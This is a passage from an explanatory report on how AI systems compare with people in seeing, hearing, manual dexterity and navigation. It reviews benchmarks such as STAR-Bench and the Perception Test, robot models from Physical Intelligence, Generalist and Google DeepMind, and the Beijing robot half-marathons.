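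Each question has four still pictures of indoor scenes, one of which doesn't belong to the same space as the others. People chose the odd one out 83.3% of the time. The best vision-language model managed 39.7%, and most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something was misleading them. Perhaps they tended to choose the picture that looked most different, which might just show the same room from an unusual angle.

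The models were less capable than their correct answers suggested, because the explanations for nearly 30% of those answers were flawed. The models had the most trouble with questions about objects that had moved or a view that had rotated.

The Princeton team also tried to improve the models' performance. Better instructions and conventional software for reconstructing a scene in three dimensions made little difference. Giving a model the true position and settings of the camera helped more, but it still got fewer than half of the questions right. Training a model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy, even in rooms that weren't in its training data. This is evidence that current designs can learn at least some of the skill and that ordinary training doesn't teach it. The improvement may not carry over to other spatial problems, such as imagining how a piece of paper will look when folded.

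The best evidence on the newest models comes from Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive visual reasoning with images and video. In Scale Labs' ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6%. The margins of error are around four points, so the first two are effectively tied. The ranking includes only models, so it doesn't show how close they are to people, but the scores clearly leave a lot of room for improvement.

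### Understanding video

The loss of detail is worse in video, which contains much more data. A 23-second clip at 30 frames a second has 690 frames. At 576 patches per frame, a model would have to process nearly 400,000 lists of numbers, so many systems use only some of the frames. Using one frame a second reduces the total to about 13,000, but someone could slip a coin from one hand to the other between two frames, and the model's input would not show the movement.

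The Perception Test uses 11,600 videos of about this length, which people around the world filmed for it. It covers memory, abstraction, physics and the meaning of what happens, and includes questions about what will happen next or what would have happened if something had been different. Burnell and colleagues cite it as a useful existing benchmark for perception.

People score 91.4% on the Perception Test, which measures understanding of short videos, according to LLM Stats' *PerceptionTest*. The best video models scored 46.2% at first, and Qwen2.5-VL later reached 73.2%. The site lists only two models, and Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025. The 18-point gap between it and people may have shrunk or closed since then. The test is a reasonable measure, but these results are too old to show whether the models of late 2026 understand short videos as well as people do.

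Describing a video is a further step because the AI has no list of answers to choose from. The OECD gives automatic video description as a typical task for level 5 of its language scale, two levels above its 2024 rating of AI.

### How a model takes in sound

A microphone records air pressure many thousands of times a second. Before an AI model processes the recording, software usually converts it into a spectrogram, a kind of picture that shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. An encoder then turns short slices of the spectrogram into lists of numbers, much as a vision encoder does with patches of an image.

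This process can also throw information away. Stereo recordings have two channels, left and right, and many systems average them into one before doing anything else. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-Bench*, demonstrated the effect with a neat trick. They took 20 recordings and put the original sound s in the left channel and its exact opposite, −s, in the right. The average is

(s + (−s)) / 2 = 0,

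which is silence. People listening to both channels could easily say what the sound was. The models consistently failed, because nothing was left for them to hear.

### Transcribing speech and telling speakers apart

Transcription has a standard measure, the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N.

S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn left at the lights" and the transcript reads "turn left at lights now", "the" is missing and "now" is extra, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

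In 2016, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers, with an error rate of just under 6%. The next year, researchers at IBM measured transcribers on the same recordings and got an error rate of 5.1%, which the Microsoft system hadn't matched. The two groups may both have measured correctly, because people make fewer errors when they are more careful or have more time. "Human level" on this test therefore depends on how the transcribers worked.

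These results don't measure how well machines recognize speech in a noisy restaurant. A fair test would play people and machines the same speech at the same signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the background noise. At 0 decibels, they are equal. Testing at several ratios would show whether machines fall behind people as the noise increases, whereas a single average over easy and hard recordings could hide this.

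Telling speakers apart is a separate problem from recognizing words, since a transcript can have every word right and still attribute half of them to the wrong person. The usual error rate is the total time during which a system misses speech, detects speech that isn't there or names the wrong speaker, divided by the total amount of speech. If a meeting has ten minutes of speech and a system misses 30 seconds, detects 15 seconds that aren't there and attributes 75 seconds to the wrong person, its error rate is 20%. People normally supply the correct answers for such tests by going over the recording carefully, so the tests don't show how well a person would do on hearing the meeting once.

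### Are models listening, or working from text?

A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture or recording without using it. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. Some questions are easy to guess from their wording, and others may have been in the model's training data. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 92.8% on MMMU with the images, but it is a different model, so the difference between the scores doesn't show how much it gained from seeing them.

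For sound, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a detailed description of each recording in two existing benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, and then answer the questions from the descriptions alone. Its performance dropped by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR.

This shows that these benchmarks mostly test what one can easily put into words, such as that a dog barks and then a door slams. It doesn't show that the model was guessing, because it had to listen to write the descriptions. But a model could do well on these benchmarks and still be poor at hearing which of two barks was louder. MMAU-Pro, a later and harder version of MMAU, includes some questions about the order of events and the direction of a sound. However, Liu and colleagues say that its spatial questions often involve a single source, and that many don't really require stereo.

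They built STAR-Bench to fill the gap. With descriptions in place of the sound, performance fell by 31.5% on questions about time and 35.2% on questions about space. The test has 2,353 multiple-choice questions of three kinds, and these are the scores in per cent:

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hearing: pitch, loudness, length, direction, height and distance | 75.6 | 46.6 | 25.3 |
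| Putting three clips of a sound in order | 88.0 | 58.5 | 14.3 |
| Working out where sounds are or how they move | 73.7 | 43.6 | 33.3 |

People averaged 79.1%, while Gemini, the best of 19 models, averaged 49.6%. Most of the open models did little better than chance.

The human scores on the second and third tasks are probably a bit too high. Liu and colleagues kept a question only if at least two-thirds of their experts got it right. This is a sensible way to remove unclear questions, but it also removes the ones people find hardest. Even so, the filtering can hardly account for a gap of about 30 points.

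Some of the basic hearing questions resemble a hearing test at a clinic. The model is given a recording and must detect whether a beep occurs in the first half, the second half or not at all, at pitches from 125 to 8,000 hertz and a wide range of volumes. In other questions, it compares two similar sounds. Gemini did reasonably well when the difference was large, but its accuracy fell sharply as the difference shrank, especially for loudness. It was better at judging how long a sound lasted.

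### Recognising sounds and what is happening

The older benchmarks largely test whether AI can recognise a kind of sound, such as a siren. The ordering task in STAR-Bench requires more than this, because all three clips may be of the same thing. For instance, a recording of water filling a container might be cut into three and shuffled. People can tell how full the container is from the changing sound, even if they can't explain how. Ordering other recordings requires knowing how events usually go, such as the steps in brushing one's teeth.

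To find out why Gemini failed, Liu and colleagues also gave it the complete recording, so that it only had to match each clip to its place. It then got 99% right, so it can evidently compare several pieces of audio and follow the instructions. Its difficulty was in noticing small changes and working out what they meant. The researchers attributed 84% of a sample of its mistakes on the ordering task to a failure to perceive fine detail. The open models hardly improved even with the complete recording, which suggests that they couldn't compare clips at all.

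Some models also explained their answers by citing what was "in the video", although there was no video. They may have been applying patterns learned in visual training to an audio recording. A correct answer explained this way is poor evidence of hearing.

McKinsey's 2020 example, working out a caller's surroundings from the background noise, was more ambitious than recognising a sound. Audio researchers study a simpler task, in which a program labels a recording as, say, a park, a tram or an airport. Programs could already do this in 2020, so it was an exaggeration to suggest that machines could learn nothing about a place from its sound. But picking a label from a short list requires much less than working out where someone is standing and what is going on around them. STAR-Bench's questions about everyday events test some of the same knowledge, though none of them is quite McKinsey's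 task.

### Locating a sound

People judge direction partly from the tiny delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. For a distant source at an angle θ from straight ahead, the delay is roughly

Δt = d sin θ / c,

where d is the distance between the ears, about 20 centimetres, and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. A sound directly to one side reaches the far ear about 0.6 thousandths of a second late. A system that averages the two channels loses this delay, along with the difference in loudness between the ears, before the model receives anything.

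That probably explains why even Gemini did so badly on the spatial questions in STAR-Bench. On the simplest, which were about the direction a sound came from, people scored 70%, the best model, MiDashengLM, scored 43.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9%. Guessing would have scored 33.3%. People also made many mistakes, at least with recordings.

Keeping both channels isn't enough by itself. One model in the comparison, BAT, was built for spatial audio and keeps both, but it scored zero on all the spatial questions. Guessing would have earned a third of the marks, so BAT probably failed to answer in the required form, and its score is weak evidence of whether it could locate sounds.

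The fault here is mainly in how the sound is prepared, and engineers could correct it without a more intelligent model. They have good reason to, since a robot in a kitchen should be able to tell where a shout came from. Some developers may have done this already, as the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

### Which of these abilities have reached the human level?

These verdicts are for late 2026 and refer to general-purpose models unless the table mentions specialised systems.

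| Ability | Have researchers measured it against people? | Has AI reached the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ordinary photographs | Yes, but against very few people | Yes, for specialised networks on ImageNet |
| Recognising objects by shape alone | Yes | No |
| Judging depth from one image | Good tests for machines, weak comparisons with people | Unclear, though specialised networks do well enough to refute McKinsey's claim |
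| Counting | Yes | No in the latest direct comparison, with models from 2025 |
| Tracing lines | Yes | No in the latest direct comparison, with models from 2025 |
| Matching views of a room | Yes | No, by a wide margin |
| Understanding short videos | Yes | Not shown; the scores are too old |
| Transcribing speech | Yes for telephone calls | Roughly, on those calls; unclear in heavy noise |
| Telling speakers apart | People mostly supply the answer key | Unclear |
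| Recognising everyday sounds | Yes, but mostly where a verbal description is enough | Unclear |
| Locating a sound | Yes | No in 2025; little evidence since |
| Inferring a scene from background noise | Only in part | Unclear |

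## Can robots use their hands as people do?

By late 2026, robots could do many manual tasks that they couldn't do in 2020, and the best systems succeeded at some simple ones about 99% of the time. No robot had the all-round skill of a human hand. Five-fingered robot hands were still unreliable at fine work, and researchers had rarely timed robots against people on the same task.

### Why hands are difficult

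The usual robot hand is still a parallel gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

Jointed fingers are also much harder to control. A program can set a pincer with a single number, the gap between its fingers. The five-fingered hand that Google DeepMind uses has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. If each had only ten positions, the hand would have 10²² possible postures, compared with ten for the pincer.

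Contact with an object adds forces that a camera can't measure directly. To lift a glass between two fingers, a robot has to squeeze hard enough for friction to hold it up:

N ≥ mg / 2μ

Here N is the force from each finger, m the mass of the glass, g the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ a measure of how well the surfaces grip. A 300-gram glass needs about 2.5 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.6. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs 7.4 newtons, though the glass may look much the same. People feel the first slight slip and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second. A robot without touch has to guess how hard to grip, and gripping too hard could break the glass.

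Soft objects are even harder to handle. Holson points out that a wooden block lies on one of six sides, whereas a towel can bunch up in countless ways. The hand also hides part of whatever it holds, and in a pocket or a bag the camera can't see the object at all.

Finally, robots have little recorded experience to learn from. The internet is full of text and pictures but has no comparable record of what hands feel. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) adds that people don't write down how to move an arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can really explain it.

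### How engineers train a robot model

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model. For *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind started with Gemini 2.0, trained it further to reason about objects in space, then trained it on recordings of robot actions, and finally adapted it to particular robots and harder tasks.

Most recordings of robot actions come from teleoperation. The operator either moves a copy of the robot's arms, and the robot matches the movements, or uses a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. A recording might last 10 to 30 seconds and contains the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands at each instant. Holson, quoted by Brooks, says the operator gets no good information about force at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them.

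The next stage is imitation. The model receives an observation o, made up of the images, the joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs a command f(o). In the simplest version, engineers adjust the model to reduce the average of

‖f(o) − a‖²

over all the recordings, where a is what the operator did. This goes wrong when there are several good ways to do something. If half the operators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the cup.

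Physical Intelligence's π0 avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε,

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the software starts with fresh noise and takes about ten small steps in the predicted direction. Some starting points lead to a movement around the left of the cup and others to one around the right, but few lead to the middle.

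A robot that only imitates has another weakness. After a small mistake, it may be in a situation that no operator ever recorded, and so make a bigger one. Reinforcement learning lets it practise. Physical Intelligence used this for π\*0.6, a model from November 2025. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble. A second network learns to estimate V, the number of time steps left until the task is finished. The value of what the robot did over k steps is then

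V(before) − V(after) − k.

If the estimated number of steps remaining falls from 100 to 80 after 10 steps, the result is +10, meaning the robot did better than expected. Engineers label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, train the model on both kinds, and then instruct it to produce the better kind.

Generalist trained the base model for *GEN-1*, from April 2026, on half a million hours of data from people doing ordinary activities while wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. Each new task then required about an hour of robot data. One reason to avoid teleoperation is that it is slow and clumsy, because the operator can't feel forces, has a poor view and must cope with a delay.

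### How the model controls a robot

A large model takes too long to work out each movement separately. In the 2025 version of Gemini Robotics, most of the model ran in a data centre and a smaller part ran on the robot. Each reply took about a quarter of a second but contained a series of movements, so the robot could still receive 50 commands a second.

In the meantime, the robot acts on slightly old information. This hardly matters when it is folding a towel, but a wet glass can slip out of its fingers in a quarter of a second. Developers can reduce the delay by running a smaller model on the robot itself. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a model, which engineers can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples.

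### What the best robots can do

Holson's household challenges were a good test of how readily a trained model takes on new jobs, because an outsider chose them. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of data for most of the tasks, including about eight for turning a sock inside out. Its robots finished 52% of attempts. Average progress over all attempts was 72%, so the failed ones got about 42% of the way through on average. In Holson's challenge with keys, a person drops them into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had the robot pick the key up from a table. The robot peeled an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules forbid, and the company didn't count that as a success.

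Paid work demands more consistency. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the π0.6 model ran a robot at a laundry without human help 92% of the time, and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The article gives no rate for a human packer for comparison.

Generalist has published the highest success rates. It compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a copy of GEN-0 that had no earlier training:

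| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. The clock ran only while the robot was folding, and Generalist didn't time a person. The robot could also recover from accidents, such as when something knocked a washer out of position in its grip. It might then put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

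Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention, including 86 T-shirts, over 200 boxes and 1,800 packs of blocks. If a robot succeeds n times out of n, and the attempts are independent, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least

0.05^(1/n).

For 200 boxes this is 98.5%, and for 86 T-shirts it is 96.6%. The calculation assumes that the company decided in advance which attempts to count. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has only a 13% chance of completing any given 200 attempts without a failure, but its makers could film until they got such a run. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, and that some jobs would require a higher rate.

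The success rate of Google DeepMind's model varied widely with the hand and the task. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which takes its figures from DeepMind's chart, the model succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time with a two-fingered gripper. With the five-fingered hand, it sealed a ziplock bag only 40% of the time and averaged in the mid-forties over five multi-finger tasks. eesel AI concludes that more degrees of freedom made the results worse. This may be right, but the tasks also differed, and a floppy plastic bag may be harder to handle with any hand. A fair comparison would have both hands seal the same bag. Parada says the team is still working towards human-level dexterity.

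An improved version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as serving food with tongs and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on task type, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. A doubling could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 10% to 20%, so these gains don't show how often the robots now succeed.

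DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It worked autonomously, with a 96% success rate. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set of ten right only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), which is probably not good enough for a car factory.

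High success on a few rehearsed tasks also doesn't show that a robot can do new ones. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that a single general model matched versions the company had tuned for particular tasks. The model could also combine skills from different tasks, and it folded laundry on a type of robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. Physical Intelligence calls these first signs, which seems fair. The model had learned about folding from other robots, so this is evidence that skill can transfer between bodies, but not that a robot can work out an entirely unfamiliar job.

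### Keys, shoelaces, clothes and surgery

The lists offer harder tests than most of these. McKinsey's original example was taking keys out of a pocket, for which a robot would have to tell a key from a coin by feel, grip the key in a narrow space and pull it out without pulling out the lining too. None of the results above tests this.

Robots are closer to matching people at tying shoelaces, one of Brooks's examples of what a six-year-old can do. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team had a two-armed robot tie the laces of a shoe on a table in a bow, using only pincers. It succeeded much more often when someone had first straightened the shoe and laid out the laces. Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots with a five-fingered hand, and DeepMind's tests of version 2.5 included tying a bow on a gift box. Robots have probably learned to tie the knot, but not on a moving foot with any kind of lace, as a child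 can.

Helping a person to dress is one of the OECD's examples of level 5, the top of its scale for handling objects. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested part of this task in 2023, in 510 trials with 17 people. Their robot pulled a sleeve over a participant's arm and covered 86% of the arm's length on average. This was an achievement, because the sleeve hides the arm and a wrong pull could hurt someone. But the robot put on only one sleeve while the participant kept still, whereas a carer may have to dress someone who is stiff, confused or in pain.

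Among the lists' examples, surgery has the most impressive result. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a central part of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs. The 17-step task was to identify the duct and the artery, clip each and cut between the clips. The robot completed all eight operations without a person taking over.

The system has two levels and learned by imitation from recordings of people operating. The upper level converts images into instructions in words, such as to grip the gallbladder or to move the left arm slightly to the right, and the lower level converts those instructions into movement. When the robot missed its target, the upper level could issue a correction, so the robot wasn't limited to a fixed sequence of movements. The researchers judged its work comparable to an expert surgeon's, though it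 was slower.

By the same formula as before, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, which would be alarming in an operating theatre. The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing. In 2022, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot stitched together the ends of cut intestines in living pigs, under a surgeon's supervision. Neither experiment comes near McKinsey's 2024 example of operating on a loved one, but together they show that a robot can do delicate work on soft tissue when the procedure is well defined and the instruments suit the robot.

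### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks argued in his September 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on them. He mainly criticized Figure and Tesla, which had announced that they would train humanoids mostly on video of people using their hands.

Brooks points out that engineers prepared the data for machine learning's successes in speech, images and text, although people often describe the networks as having learned everything from raw data. The engineers split sound into frequencies, arranged pixels in a grid and divided text into tokens. They could do this because people had spent a century or more finding out how to record and transmit speech and pictures. Nobody has comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

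Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment by Roland Johansson of Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that video leaves out much of what a robot has to learn. He adds that robot models learn to react to what their sensors register at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

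The match experiment supports a weaker claim than Brooks needs. The woman did light the match, so touch at the fingertips made her faster and surer but wasn't essential. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch, so touch probably matters more to learning than the experiment suggests.

Holson's challenges, which Brooks had cited in the same essay as examples of the dexterity robots lacked, soon provided a more direct test. As quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain in challenge*, Holson had expected spreading peanut butter to need force feedback and handling keys to need a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and pincers, and Holson admitted he was wrong. He told Scientific American that the approach simply works with more video demonstrations.

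Cameras may have been enough because they can reveal force indirectly. For example, peanut butter visibly spreads when a knife presses on it. A robot also measures the position of its own joints, so if its gripper is set to close to 10 millimetres but stops at 14, something is resisting it. These cues work for fairly large forces, but are less likely to reveal a glass slipping slightly.

These results show that robots can do some tasks of this difficulty without a sense of touch. They don't refute Brooks's claim about humanoids, because Physical Intelligence's robots had pincers instead of human-like hands, learned from demonstrations on the robots, and failed almost half the time. Six days before publishing these results, the company had reported that larger robot models are better at learning from videos of people. Generalist's GEN-1 later reached 99% on some tasks after first learning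 from people. Both findings are evidence against Brooks's doubts about human data, but Generalist collected its human data with wearable devices rather than ordinary video, and GEN-1 still needed an hour of robot data for each task.

Figure's choices partly support Brooks. Its next humanoid had touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms. In January 2026 the company showed the robot, controlled by a model called Helix 02, using them to pick out single pills and push a measured amount of liquid from a syringe. Touch is most likely to help with tasks like these, where the fingers hide the object and a small error in force matters. But a video doesn't show how much the touch sensors contribute. To find out, researchers would have to train the same robot on the same tasks with and without the touch readings.

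Brooks is also too pessimistic about recording touch. MIT describes a sensor called GelSight, a block of soft rubber with reflective paint on one face and a camera behind it. When an object presses into the rubber, coloured lights shine on the dent from different angles, and a computer works out the dent's shape from the colours. This produces a picture that engineers can store and feed to a neural network like any other. They still lack a large collection of such recordings, and a standard sensor that would let different laboratories add to it. GelSight also covers only a small patch of a robot's hand, and it doesn't sense everything that skin does.

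Brooks also predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, had said in March 2025 that the problem would be solved in only a few years, according to Scientific American. The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that Brooks's estimate may be too long, but the trial was a proof of concept, and nobody has shown that it would make money.

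### Why hand skill is hard to measure

A language model's test score depends mostly on the model, but a robot's also depends on its arms, grippers and cameras, and on where the table is. Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt the shirt challenge because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, which isn't evidence about the model's ability. According to the OECD, a description of a handling task has to cover the movements, the objects, the surroundings, and limits such as time and the space around the object. Two laboratories that both report on "folding laundry" may differ in all of these.

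Trials are also slow. Suppose a robot's true success rate is p = 0.8. The standard error of the rate measured in n attempts is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 9 percentage points for 20 attempts. The result could easily be anywhere from 62% to 98%, so a test of that size can't separate a good robot from a mediocre one. Narrowing the range to 3 points either side takes about 680 attempts. At two minutes each, including the time to put everything back, that is 23 hours of work for one task.

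Companies can't easily avoid choosing what to show, and they have an obvious reason to choose their best footage. Sped-up video can also mislead. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) includes a video of a partner's robot in Utah at twice normal speed. The company labels it clearly, but someone who sees the clip elsewhere may not know it was sped up.

RoboArena, which researchers at seven universities set up in 2025, is an attempt at independent comparison. All the laboratories use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any task, runs two models on it without knowing which is which, and says which did better. The organisers combine these judgements into a ranking. The first study included more than 600 paired trials of seven models. Because evaluators choose their own tasks, developers can't prepare for a fixed test. But the ranking covers only models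 that run on this arm, which has a simple gripper, and it doesn't include people, so the top model could still be far below the human level.

The assembly boards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) let every laboratory test robots on the same parts with the same clearances, which makes differences in scores easier to interpret. One board has pegs, gears, nuts and electrical plugs for the robot to insert and remove. Others have belts to stretch over pulleys and cables to thread through clips. Evaluators record how many parts the robot handles correctly and how long it takes. However, the boards suit factory work and contain no food, clothing or skin. A team could also do well with a tool made for pegs instead of a general-purpose hand.

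Laboratories could compare robots with people by using tests that therapists already use to assess hands. In the nine-hole peg test, a person puts nine small pegs into holes and takes them out again, which takes a healthy adult about 20 seconds. In the box and block test, the person has a minute to move as many wooden blocks as possible over a partition. Both tests have published scores for people of different ages, so a laboratory could test a robot under the same rules and report what share of adults it beats. These tests would measure speed and accuracy only with small rigid objects. Tasks such as getting keys out of a pocket or a sleeve onto a stiff arm would need new tests, which people would have to take first to provide a baseline.

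## Can robots move about and find their way as people do?

Humanoid robots can now run faster than any person, and driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Robots are much less reliable at entering a house they have never seen and doing a job there. McKinsey's "navigation" and the OECD's "robotic intelligence" each combine three abilities: moving a body, working out one's location, and planning a route through an unfamiliar place. A remote-controlled robot can run well without working out its location or planning a route.

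### Running a half-marathon

Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025 and another in April 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning |
| Time | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s |
| Steering | Followed a person wearing a signalling device | Autonomous |
| Falls by the winner | One | One, after hitting a barricade near the end |
| Field | 21 robots | More than 100 teams |

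Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that in the first race, operators steered most of the robots by joystick while running alongside, and only four finished within the four-hour limit. The winner needed three batteries.

The 2026 winner, made by the phone company Honor, beat the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. A remote-controlled Honor robot was even faster, finishing in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). That robot lost because the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57 minutes 59 seconds. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously.

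Robots running "autonomously" could still receive some human help. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), the rules let staff intervene in four kinds of situation, and support teams followed in vehicles in case a battery ran low or overheated. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that people helped Lightning up when it fell, and Yang's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026) adds that staff made adjustments before it went on.

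The record is good evidence about motors, cooling and balance, since Lightning averaged about 7 metres a second on a course with sharp turns and slopes of up to 8%. It is weak evidence about navigation, because the organisers had laid out the route and kept the robots apart from the human runners. It also doesn't show that a robot can get up by itself after a fall. The roboticist Alan Fern told the New York Times that the race reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any major scientific advance.

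Robots have since beaten human sprint records too. In August 2026 a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). Another robot at the same games finished in 9.39 seconds, then immediately lost its balance and crashed. A robot that runs fast may still be unable to stop safely, which matters more than speed in a kitchen.

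Engineers usually teach a robot to run by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for, say, moving forward without falling or wasting energy. They also vary the simulated friction and weight so that the gait still works on a real robot that doesn't quite match the simulation. The resulting gait can surprise them. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes a robot that won a 400-metre race with its hands in front of its face. Its developers had designed a human arm swing, but swinging the arms fast overheats the shoulder joints, and the robot learned a posture in training that avoids this.

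An earlier and slower test is more informative about everyday movement. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot ANYmal had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. The robot combined data from its cameras and its legs, so it could cope when snow or tall grass made the camera data misleading. The hike would be harder for a two-legged robot, and a person can do it while carrying a child.

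### Making a map while using it

A robot in a strange building needs a map to work out where it is, but it needs to know where it is to draw the map. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) solves both problems together:

1. The robot estimates how far it has moved, for example by counting the turns of its wheels.
2. It measures the distance and direction to things it can recognise, such as a door frame.
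3. It matches these to things already on its map, and adds any that are new.
4. It corrects its estimate of its own position, giving more weight to the more reliable measurement.
5. When it returns to a place it has been before, it adjusts the whole route so that the two ends meet. This step is called loop closure.

In the simplest case, the fourth step is a weighted average. If two measurements x₁ and x₂ have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best estimate is

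x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the robot has moved 10 metres as measured from its wheels, with a typical error of 0.4 metres, and 10.5 metres as measured from the door frame, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The combined estimate is 10.4 metres, with a typical error of about 0.18 metres, which is smaller than either measurement's.

Loop closure matters because small errors build up. A robot that misjudges its direction by one degree will be half a metre off course after 30 metres, enough to miss a doorway. But closing a loop wrongly is worse than not closing it. If the robot mistakes one hotel corridor for another that looks the same, it will distort its map to join two places that are far apart. Furniture that has been moved and glass walls also cause trouble.

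Once a robot has a map, planning a route is fairly easy. Software divides the floor into small squares, gives each a penalty for crossing it, and searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. Without a map, the robot has to explore, often by heading for a frontier, a boundary between the space it has seen and the space it hasn't.

Robots could find their way through difficult places soon after McKinsey's primer appeared. In September 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA sent teams of robots into an underground course of tunnels and caves that they had no map of. One person per team could supervise from outside, though the radio link often failed. The winning team, CERBERUS, found 23 of 40 hidden objects within an hour and located each to within five metres.

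### Following an instruction to an object

A SLAM map records where the walls are but not which room is the kitchen. To respond to "find me something to dry my hands", a robot also has to connect words to places. In a common modular design, speech recognition turns the request into text, and a language model works out that the target is a towel. As the robot moves, a vision model compares each part of the camera image with the word "towel", and a depth camera shows where on the map any match belongs. If there is no match yet, the robot chooses a frontier that is likely to lead to one, such as a bathroom door. It then plans a path, checks the object when it arrives, and keeps searching if it was wrong.

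The alternative is to train a single network to turn images and an instruction directly into movements. Theophile Gervet and colleagues compared the two designs in 2023 by sending a robot to find objects in six real homes it had no map of. The design with separate parts succeeded 90% of the time. The single network's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the homes, largely because real camera images differ from simulated ones. A high score in a simulator is therefore poor evidence of how well a robot will do in real homes, at least for networks trained that way.

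Most navigation benchmarks are simulated all the same, because a simulator can run thousands of trials overnight. Besides success, they usually report a measure called SPL, which penalises detours:

SPL = average of S × l / max(p, l).

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that walks 20 metres to reach its target when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5.

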